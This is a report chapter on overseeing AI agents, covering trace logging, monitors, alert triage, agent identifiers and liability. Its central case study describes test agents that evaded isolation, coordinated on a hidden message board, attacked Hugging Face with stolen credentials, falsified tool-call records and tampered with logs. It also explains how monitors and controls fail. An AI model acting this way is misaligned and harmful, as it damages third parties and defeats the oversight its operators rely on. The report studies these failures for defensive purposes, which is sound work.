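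Users often see still less. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, 10 show detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning, and 6 show summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. In a separate count, 12 offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information, so some companies may keep detailed records internally, but users who can't see those records have little basis for stepping in.

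Keeping full traces in one place would help investigators, but it would also help thieves and competitors. A full trace of the refund would include the customer's address, the shop's instructions to its agents and details of its suppliers' systems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. To measure their full ability, it switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating their behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700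 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which took place mainly from 11 to 13 July.

Much was visible in a single agent's transcript. Typically, the agent had a task with no legitimate solution, looked for a way to cheat, and came across the message board. It often acknowledged in its written reasoning that the attack was outside its assignment. In at least 20% of the transcripts, the agent showed a clear interest in tampering with its own record.

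The scale and organisation became clear only when METR matched the transcripts with the messages. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments for the others, and in a single transcript the result could look like an ordinary crash. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned Hugging Face.

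OpenAI's technical report, published the same day in August, describes another pattern that no single transcript could show. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI could have counted failures by task to decide where to look first.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice:

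| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using message boards in June |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Responders found the board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after heavy agent activity had made an internal service unavailable | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
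| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in, from the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated and soon stopped the tests |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies found the link |

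Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says, more mildly, that with hindsight some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The entry for 27 June supports Axios' conclusion. The alert worked and the responders found the message board, but the people on call judged that the test could continue. In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know how significant the agents' communication was.

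Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted detection of unusual activity. The company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on an outside service where the agent had run code. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a passage in which Hugging Face refers to "the agent" in the singular, so the work of hundreds of agents could look like the work of one to the company under attack.

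OpenAI and Hugging Face had no shared trace ID, and they connected their records partly by luck. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its investigators had come across one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside account. Even inside OpenAI, the records were hard to connect. The transcripts that METR received had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

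METR also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had made a tool call look different from what it ran. All the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different runs or logs. Traces are safest when they are written by software the agent cannot access.

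### Rules and classifiers

Fixed rules, such as the refund service's limit on payments, are the first layer of monitoring. They can block an action before it happens, but they cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. A limit of £50 per refund would let 100 agents pay out £5,000 in an hour, unless the shop also capped the total. OpenAI's agents got around rules that restricted their internet access. In its report, OpenAI now recommends several independent controls, so that one failure doesn't expose the whole system.

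Automated classifiers are usually small models that score each message or action for signs of a particular danger. OpenAI reports that the classifiers it uses for customers would have flagged the ExploitGym outputs as unsafe. But ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a classifier that flags hacking would flag the assigned work as well as the attack on Hugging Face. It could have blocked both, but its flags wouldn't necessarily have shown that agents had left the test.

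### Models that read actions and reasoning

A second model can take more of the context into account. OpenAI's coding product has an "auto-review" mode, in which another model checks tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions it would also have flagged, so these results don't show whether people could keep up with checking the flagged actions.

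Monitors can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI had done this mainly for its internal coding agents, and only later extended it to training and evaluation. The company believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It reached this view after studying the incident, and METR's investigation didn't cover the claim. A fairer test would use incidents the monitor's developers had never seen.

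The models' reasoning was unusually informative in this case. OpenAI found that it was highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. METR observed that agents tried to falsify their actions but not their reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read both. METR isn't sure why, but one possibility it raises is that OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning, which may leave models unconcerned about who reads it. If later models learn to write less candid reasoning, monitoring it will become less useful, and a monitor that reads only actions might not detect the change.

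The reviewing model can also be wrong. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. The model missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-looking description, the reviewer's summary didn't make the deception clear. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

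GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but couldn't rule them out. This is a more serious form of the shared-model problem in the refund example, because the checker may share the agent's tendency to break rules as well as its blind spots.

Cost is another limit. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free model credits in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went on the message board and repeated analyses. Few companies would spend that much on every run, so most will need a cheap monitor to pick out the runs to review closely.

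### Too many alerts

A cheap monitor can bury its users in alerts. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor detects 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

$$0.95 \times 100 = 95 \text{ true alerts} \qquad 0.01 \times 999{,}900 = 9{,}999 \text{ false alerts}$$

At two minutes per alert, people would need about 336 hours to review one day's alerts, or 42 eight-hour shifts. Fewer than one alert in 100 would be real:

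$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for each real one will probably start to dismiss them quickly. Improving detection does nothing about this, while reducing false alarms helps a great deal:

| Monitor | True alerts | False alerts | Harmful actions missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 5 | 336 |
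| Detects 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1 | 337 |
| Detects 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 5 | 36 |
| First monitor, then a model that keeps 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones | 86 | 500 | 14 | 20 |

The setup in the last row is the most practical for many companies, because the expensive model reads only 10,094 actions instead of a million. However, this setup discards nine or ten of the real alerts.

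Linked records offer another way to cut the work. Suppose the million actions belong to 20,000 runs of 50 actions each, and the harmful ones are concentrated in five runs with 20 each. The company could ask people to look only at runs with three or more alerts. If false alarms occur independently, the chance that a harmless run has that many is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{50}{k}\,0.01^{k}\,0.99^{50-k} \approx 1.4\%$$

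People would then review about 280 runs instead of 10,094 actions, and would almost certainly see all five harmful runs. In practice, though, an unusual but legitimate task may set off many false alarms in the same run. A harmful run that needs only one or two bad actions, such as a single large payment, would never reach the threshold. Severe alerts therefore still need to go to a person immediately.

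This method would also have missed part of the pattern at OpenAI, where each agent had its own run. To identify the group, a monitor would have had to link runs that were meant to be separate, for example by detecting that many agents were reading and writing in the same unexpected place.

OpenAI has since set time limits for handling alerts. Its reasoning monitors should notify someone within 30 minutes of surfacing a concern, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. This differs from what happened on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. Pausing when in doubt is sensible for a severe alert, but it would be unworkable for 10,000 alerts a day.

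### Approval by people

Asking a person before each action avoids false alarms in one sense, since the person sees everything, but they may stop looking. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that these users had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. It argues that laws shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer.

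The data support the first part of that argument better than the second. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were evidently paying attention, but the figures don't show that they caught harmful actions. Most were also writing software, which a person can test before using. That may not be possible with a refund or a medical decision. Anthropic also has an interest in lighter rules because it sells the product.

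On the simplest tasks, 87% of customers' tool calls had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Claude Code partly compensated for the lower involvement by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but it is unknown whether it asked at the right moments.

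Approval makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the tool calls as irreversible, with sending an email to a customer as one example. At that rate, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would still need 8,000 approvals a day, which would take 267 hours at two minutes each. The company would have to require approval for fewer actions, perhaps only making large payments and deleting records.

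Products differ in when they ask for user approval. In the AI Agent Index, three coding and command-line agents require confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as payments. Five products let users watch critical actions live. Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet did not let users take part once a task had begun.

### Stopping a system

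Monitoring is of little use if nobody can act on what it detects. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. Four others ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. These four may have undocumented controls, but a user would have to find them during an emergency. Some business platforms don't let customers stop one agent without stopping them all, which makes people hesitate when only one is misbehaving.

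Stopping a group of agents is harder than stopping one. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July, the company reported that it had shut down all work with the family of internal models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found another version of that family still running.

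Material that agents leave behind can remain usable after their runs end. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found access material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. Responders therefore have to remove messages, accounts and credentials as well as end the runs. OpenAI is building tools that can halt tests by type of agent or task, and is working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

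### Logging built into frameworks

A framework is a convenient place to record what agents do, because its code already handles the model calls, tool calls and handovers. If a few popular frameworks logged these by default, many developers who had never planned to keep logs would have them. One monitoring tool could read all the logs if they followed a common format. Logging at the MCP connection could cover even more agents, since 20 of the 30 products in the Index support MCP, including some from companies that write their own scaffolds.

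OpenAI's preliminary tests after the incident give some support to the idea that defaults matter. Its production scaffold and standing instructions reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. However, this result is about agents' behavior rather than record-keeping.

Storing the context for each action is probably easier than reading it. If each of a million daily actions came with 10,000 tokens of context, the company would have 10 billion tokens a day, or about 40 gigabytes of plain text. Much of this would repeat earlier context, so software could save only the changes. Having a model read it all would cost $10,000 a day at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

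Privacy is a harder problem. The refund trace contains a customer's messages and perhaps a photo of her kitchen. By default, a framework could record only which agent called which tool, when and for how long, and leave out the text. That record would reveal endless loops and repeated payments, but not that the intake agent had left the replacement kettle out of its summary. The work on failure attribution found that missing inputs make the faulty step much harder to locate.

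Developers can also turn logging off. Some will do so to save money or avoid keeping evidence against themselves, but others will have good reasons. OpenAI switched off its classifiers to measure what its models could do without them. A framework's default also does not apply to the many teams that write their own agent loop.

The attack on Hugging Face also shows that framework logs can miss messages between agents. OpenAI's models had an official tool for working together, which software could easily log, but during the tests the agents communicated through a service intended for something else. A framework's log of handovers would have missed those messages unless it also captured the tool calls that carried them and someone recognised what they were. The alerts in June and July came from tools that monitor networks, accounts and servers. Framework logs are useful alongside those tools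 but would not replace them well.

Frameworks could make a smaller change with little effort by attaching the same random trace ID to every model request in a run. A provider such as Anthropic could then tell which requests belong together, even if it had never seen the customer's code. It would also learn more about how its customers' systems work, and some customers would object. Anthropic calls for companies and researchers to develop privacy-preserving ways to link requests.

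## What outsiders can find out about an agent

A website that an agent visits receives only a series of requests, which may look like those of a person using a browser. Regulators and researchers usually have to start with what the agent's developer has published. At the end of 2025, more than half of the safety questions about the 30 products in the AI Agent Index had no public answer, and only one product signed its web requests so that websites could verify where they came from. Researchers have proposed identifiers, logs and registries to fill these gaps, but all depend heavily on cooperation from the companies that run agents.

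### The method behind the AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 products, or 1,350 in all. The fields cover the company behind the product, its models and tools, how users control it, how it identifies itself to websites, and what safety tests its developer has reported. Seven researchers divided the fields by subject, so that a specialist could judge the same question for every product. At least one colleague reviewed each entry, and the team discussed the 37 fields where reviewers found discrepancies. GPT-5.2 then searched the web for possible mistakes, and people checked what it found.

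The researchers used only public information and corrections from developers. They opened accounts and tried demonstrations where they could, but didn't test how the agents behave. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and the researchers received substantive comments on just 4 of the 30 products. The entries describe the products as they were on 31 December 2025.

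The researchers entered "None" in a field if they confirmed that something was absent, and "None found" if they found no public information about it. A developer that tests its agent thoroughly but publishes nothing gets the same "None found" as one that has never tested it. This makes the Index good evidence of what an outsider can learn, but weaker evidence of how safe the products are. METR, for instance, could study the agents behind the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI gave it access to their transcripts.

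### What developers had published

The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps were concentrated in the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, of which 135 (56%) were empty. For all the other fields together, the share was much lower:

$$\frac{227-135}{1{,}350-240} = \frac{92}{1{,}110} \approx 8.3\%$$

Developers mostly document their products' features, ownership and price. Safety information was missing most often for business platforms (66% of fields), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%). Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's product each had information in only one.

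| What an outsider might look for | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to report security flaws, or a reward for finding them | 18 |
| Scores on tests of capability | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card about the agent | 4 |
| Documented safety testing by a third party | 3 |
| Published, stable identifiers for the agent's web traffic | 7 |
| Signed web requests | 1 |

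A system card is a developer's report on a system's tests and risks. Staufer and colleagues list four that cover an agent: those for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the same paper, they count only the cards for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, so the total seems to depend on how closely a card must focus on the agent.

For 21 of the 30 products, the researchers found no documented default for telling people they are dealing with an AI. Their summary that most agents "do not disclose" this goes further than the evidence, since they didn't observe the agents in use. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the businesses that use them, so someone who writes to a shop's refund service may have to rely on the shop to tell her that an agent is answering.

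These figures are a year old. OpenAI's Agent Builder, one of the 30 products, closed in November 2026, and other developers may have published new tests or changed how their agents identify themselves. A buyer should check each item in an Index entry against the current product.

### Why a report on the model is not enough

Many developers can point to a safety report on the model inside their product. Such a report can show, for example, how often the model helps with a dangerous request, but not whether a shop's payment agent checks for an approval before it sends money, because that depends on the scaffold. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers may get false assurance from documents that cover only the model.

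Security certificates leave a similar gap. HubSpot's Breeze, which runs on OpenAI's models, has several certificates, and HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into the system. The company gives neither the methods nor the results. Even a detailed report on such a test would mostly describe how well the system keeps intruders out, whereas an agent can also do harm while following a legitimate but badly worded request.

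Nearly all the products in the Index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. The exceptions are mainly Chinese developers, which run their own. This concentration makes part of an evaluator's job easier, because a weakness found in one family is a reason to check every product that uses it. But the evaluator still has to test the products. Suppose a business platform lets its customers choose among three models and switch each of ten tools on or off. The number of possible agents is then

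$$3 \times 2^{10} = 3{,}072$$

and tests of the three models alone don't show what any of these agents will do with its tools.

The same concentration means that an outage, a price rise or a fault in one model family can affect many products at once. Nine of the 30 products explicitly let customers choose between model suppliers. Customers can then leave a faulty model more easily, but outsiders have more difficulty assessing the product because they may not know which model a customer has chosen.

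### Identifiers, logs and monitoring

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways to give outsiders more information: agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. All three start with the operator, the company that runs an agent, or the model inside it, as a service. The operator already receives the agent's inputs and outputs, so it can label, record or block them.

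Suppose a customer's shopping agent asks the kettle shop for a refund. An identifier would work like this:

1. The operator attaches the identifier to the request, for instance in a header, a short field that travels with a web request.
2. The shop uses the identifier to look up an agent card. The card could describe the model and its test results, this agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it.
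3. The shop accepts the request, refuses it or asks for more assurance.
4. If the agent turns out to be part of a fraud, a regulator matches the identifier to the card and asks the operator to investigate or shut the agent down.

This card would contain much more than the agent cards in A2A.

An identifier could show only that a request came from an agent, which would be enough for a website that wants to count its automated visitors. Tracing a fraud requires an identifier for the particular agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for single instances, such as one chat session, by analogy with identifying an individual Boeing 747 rather than all 747s. It argues that the case for them is strongest where agents make financial transactions or contact people.

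Hugging Face might have learned from instance identifiers that many agents were attacking it, but only if the agents' traffic had still passed through the software that attaches the identifiers.

Chan and colleagues suggest that both operators and outside services keep activity logs, since each sees a different part of what an agent does. Some logs may have to be kept long after the agent stops running, because harm can appear late or a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory. A researcher might get only statistics from the logs, while an investigator who showed a compelling need could obtain records that name a user.

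Real-time monitoring gives outsiders the least information, because the operator or service does the checking and decides what to report. Chan and colleagues think it works best for clear rules, such as spending limits. Its advantage over logs is that the operator can check an action without storing it. Some business customers pay for services that keep no logs.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) includes such measures in a broader plan for shared systems outside the agents. These systems would connect actions to the people responsible, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm. Detecting and repairing harm is the least developed of these tasks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Even if the shop could identify every agent that contacted it, it might have no standard way to get a wrong payment reversed.

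Another approach traces an agent only after it has attracted suspicion, so the agent needs no identifier in advance. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a method in which an authority places a "canary", a recognisable piece of content, where the agent will take it in. The company that supplies the agent then searches its traffic for the canary to find the account responsible. In tests on real agents, canaries made of particular words were almost always detectable when nobody tried to hide them. Canaries that rely on meaning survived paraphrasing, and trying to filter them out made the agents worse at their tasks. The method reveals nothing about users whose agents never come under suspicion, but it needs a supplier that can search the traffic, so it can't trace an agent whose owner runs an open model privately.

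### Signed requests and registries

Seven products in the Index publish the internet addresses they use and a stable "User-Agent" string, a line of text that identifies software to websites. Anyone can copy the string, so websites have to check the addresses to catch impostors. Six other products look like ordinary visitors because they use strings like Google Chrome's and connect from home or local addresses.

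A digital signature is much harder to fake. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests under RFC 9421, a technical standard for signing web messages. OpenAI holds a private key and publishes a matching public one. If $m$ stands for the signed parts of a request, such as the address and the time, the signature $\sigma$ is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\ m)$$

and the website checks it by computing

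$$\mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},\ m,\ \sigma)$$

The check fails if someone has changed $m$ or signed it with another key. A valid signature shows the kettle shop that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not which customer the agent works for, whether she asked for a refund, or whether her kettle is broken.

Outsiders learn even less from a missing signature, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. A website that refused unsigned requests would turn away its human visitors along with unidentified agents. Requiring signatures is therefore more practical on connections meant only for software, or for a few risky actions such as large payments.

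The website also has to check whose public key it is using. This is easy for a company as well known as OpenAI, but with thousands of operators someone would have to keep a registry linking each key or identifier to a responsible party. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one organisation, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. The shop might call its payment agent "agent 7", which would mean nothing to the courier. A global identifier could lead the courier to the shop's system, which would confirm that the agent exists.

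| Measure | Who issues or keeps it | Who checks it | What a dishonest party can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The operator | Websites, services and regulators | Leave it off, or copy another agent's if it is unsigned |
| Signed request | The holder of the private key | Any website with the public key | Send unsigned requests that imitate a person |
| Registry entry | A registry or independent certifier | Websites and regulators | Register through a front company |
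| Activity log | The operator and the services | Auditors and investigators with access | Run the agent privately and keep no log |
| Real-time monitoring | The operator and the services | The same companies, as the agent acts | Split a harmful task between several operators |
| Canary | An authority | The agent's supplier | Use a model without a supplier |

Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to reach people who run agents themselves. Companies that rent out computing power could ask their largest customers to prove that they use visibility measures. This wouldn't catch a single agent on a home computer, but a fraud with thousands of agents would need more hardware. Banks and other services could also refuse agents without a trusted identifier. The agents could then pretend to be human, so the service might have to ask for proof of identity for risky actions. An agent could forge or steal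 that proof.

Honest operators also have a reason not to identify their agents, since websites may block the ones they recognise. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that an agent can compare prices and buy a product without its user seeing any advertisements, which threatens some websites' income. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because its Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent, and has since sued the company. Perplexity argues that its assistants work like human assistants when they fetch pages for a user. On that view, they needn't obey robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. Identification is unlikely to spread on the open web unless agents that identify themselves get something in return, such as faster or more reliable access.

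### Where standards stand

NIST, the US government's standards institute, is the most active public body in this area. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that NIST's AI centre started the initiative in February 2026 to promote industry-led standards, support open-source protocols, and advance research on agent security and identity.

In the same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The centre asked how companies should identify agents and what information an identity should include. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* adds the question of whether an identity should last beyond a particular task. The centre received more than 600 responses.

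On 27 August, NIST's *Back to the Future* reported that people commonly give agents their own passwords, which makes accountability harder. If a customer's agent uses her password to request a refund, the shop's records will show that she requested it herself. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Companies can already do much of this for their own agents. For example, OAuth 2.0 lets a program act for someone with limited access and without their password. It is harder to do for consumer agents, because a shop has almost no control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from a person. Work on credentials that connect a consumer's agent to its user is still at an early stage.

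*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with ten principles. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, each agent should have an identity separate from its user's but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practical guide with example systems.

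These principles are guidance, and they mainly help organisations control agents they already know about. They are less useful to a website dealing with an unknown visitor. Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reports that no single standard for agent identity had won formal approval by mid-year. In August, Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said that the US government also had no unified system across its agencies for identifying AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

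The main thing missing is agreement on what to identify, since RFC 9421 already supplies the cryptography. Flanagan describes a discussion at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Participants were still working out whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The answer affects what a website learns when an agent starts a helper to do part of a task.

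### Objections and replies

The strongest objection is about privacy. As people hand more of their affairs to agents, records of what the agents do reveal more about their users' lives. Flanagan gives the example of someone who wants a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Her instructions to the agent would reveal much more than a list of the airline websites she visited. Services that saw the same identifier could also combine what each of them knew. Chan and colleagues add that governments or operators could abuse the records for surveillance, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because their activity passes through a few companies.

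Chan and colleagues reply that operators should collect no more than the risk justifies, and that investigators should see personal details only when they need them. Independent trusts could also hold the data for users. Flanagan notes that a service can often check that an agent has permission to act without learning who gave it. An operator could also give the agent a different identifier for each website, so that the websites couldn't match their records. The operator could still link those records, however, and a regulator looking for one fraud across many websites would need those links. Users' privacy and the regulator's needs can't both be fully met, so the most important decision is who may link the records and on what grounds.

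Researchers can avoid part of the problem by giving agents test tasks instead of reading people's logs, an approach mentioned in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024). Test tasks can show that an agent fails to identify itself, but not how many people use it to move money.

Gatekeeping by large firms is a separate worry. If banks and shops accepted only agents from a few certified operators, people would have to use those operators even if they logged too much or served the user's language badly. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and requiring identifiers only for risky services. They also point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically gives websites free security certificates. A similar body could certify agents without favouring large companies. But Let's Encrypt confirms only that someone controls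 a web address, so a fraudulent shop can get a certificate as easily as an honest one. Free, automatic identifiers for agents would keep the market open, but people could learn little from them about whether an agent is trustworthy.

For open-source authors, the concern is the work involved. Chan and colleagues propose shared, open-source software for identifiers, paid for by outside funders, so that someone who runs an agent at home could add one easily. They would also prioritize identifiers for business use over personal use, perhaps requiring them only of companies above a certain size. These measures deal well with the work of attaching an identifier, but keeping an agent card accurate takes continuing effort. The maintainers of a framework such as LangChain couldn't keep cards accurate for the agents built with their code, because they don't know who runs those agents or which tools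 the agents use.

Chan and colleagues also suggest an alternative to shutting out agents that lack identifiers. Courts and regulators could be more lenient towards people who run their own agents and have adopted the measures, much as some American health-privacy rules reward good security practice. This would give careful users a reason to adopt the measures and leave services open to everyone else, but it wouldn't influence a fraudster who expects never to be traced.

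## Who is answerable when control is divided

When a system with components from several parties causes harm, the party at fault, the party that could have prevented the harm and the party that can afford to pay for it may be three different parties. The rules in force in December 2026 only partly address this, and they require little of the people who write open-source components. Even when one company clearly controls a system, those affected may not learn of harm promptly. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI had both built and operated broke into an Australian government website, and the government learned of it 12 weeks later.

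### One payment to the wrong person

Suppose the kettle shop paid a software firm, the integrator, to build its refund service and connect it to an outside payments server. The server's author then releases an update with a bug that makes the server look up recipients by surname and postcode instead of by order number. A customer called Jones is due £40, but the server pays a neighbour who is also called Jones.

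The shop's agents made no mistake, because they sent the right order number and the right amount. Six parties had some connection with the payment:

| Party | What it could know | What it could change | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text of each model call, but not where the money went | The model | The shop's access to the model |
| Framework maintainers | Their own code, but not who runs it | Defaults in the next version | Nothing that is already running |
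| Tool author | The bug, and every payment if it hosts the server | The faulty lookup | The server, if it hosts it |
| Integrator | How the parts fit together, and the results of its tests | The checks around each payment | The service, if it still has access |
| Deployer (the shop) | The order, the customer and the receipt | Limits, approvals and the choice of tool | The whole service |
| User (the customer) | That her money hasn't arrived | Nothing | Nothing, though she can complain |

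The tool's author made the mistake and was the only party able to correct it at the source. If the receipt named the recipient, the shop could have caught the mistake by checking the receipt against the order. If the receipt showed only the amount, the shop could not have noticed until the customer complained. If the shop leaves the server connected for another week after the complaint, it has chosen to risk that week's payments.

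The customer's claim is simple because the shop still owes her £40. The shop can ask the neighbour to return the money, but it is harder to determine whether it can recover its loss from anyone else. The answer affects which of the six has a reason to be careful next time.

### Lessons from the law on human agents

The common law of agency grew out of centuries of disputes over work that one person, called the principal, delegated to another. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* draws on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, to examine how much of that law could apply to software.

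Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for an agent's wrongful act if the act was within the authority the principal gave, or if the principal approved it afterwards. A principal is also liable for harm caused by its own carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. The second rule suits the refund case better. A court applying it would ask whether the shop tested the payments server before connecting it and whether anyone checked the payments later.

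The Restatement limits liability for carelessness to foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. Whether harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how a court describes it. Anyone could foresee that a payment system might pay the wrong person, even though nobody at the shop could have foreseen a lookup by surname and postcode.

Other parts of agency law apply poorly to AI agents. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, and must answer to the principal for what the subagent does. If the shop's policy agent passes a question to the courier's agent, the policy agent can't be held responsible for what the courier's agent does, because it is software with no money or legal standing. Penalties such as fines and prison also fail. They deter people who might put their own interests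 first, but an AI agent may not value money or freedom, and it often does harm because it can't do the task.

Agency law could even reward carelessness, because a principal's liability usually depends on how much control it has over the agent. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that an operator could then escape liability by not controlling its AI program. For example, a shop that removed its approval step would have a better defence than one that kept it.

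It can also be unclear who the principal is. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises a test from the legal scholar Anat Lior, based on who was involved in the agent's actions, who had the power to supervise it and who could control it directly. For the refund service, the shop meets all three criteria. For a shopping agent that a customer rents by the month, different parties may meet them, because the customer sets the task while the developer controls how the agent behaves. The review notes that this whole approach relies on common law and leaves out other legal traditions, including the civil law used in most of Europe.

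For these reasons, few of these writers want courts to treat software as a legal agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and Kolt also says he isn't proposing to apply it directly. Agency law's most useful contribution is probably the idea that someone can be careless in choosing or supervising an agent.

### Where to put the duty

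One view is that the deployer should be answerable because it chose to delegate. The shop saves on wages, decides what the agents may do and is the only party the customer has dealt with. Kolt cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one shouldn't reduce anyone's duty of care. If the shop's cashier had paid the wrong Jones, the shop wouldn't expect the customer to pursue the maker of the till.

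But a small shop can't inspect a hosted model or a closed payments server. Making it bear every loss may also leave the party that could prevent the loss with little reason to do so. Economists often test this by comparing the cost of a precaution, $B$, with the harm it would prevent, which is the probability of the harm, $p$, times its size, $L$. The precaution is worth taking if

$$B < pL$$

Suppose the bug misdirects one refund in 2,000, and a shop makes 10,000 refunds of £40 a year. If 500 similar shops use the server, the annual losses in pounds are

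$$\text{one shop: } \frac{10{,}000}{2{,}000}\times 40 = 200 \qquad\qquad \text{all shops: } 500 \times 200 = 100{,}000$$

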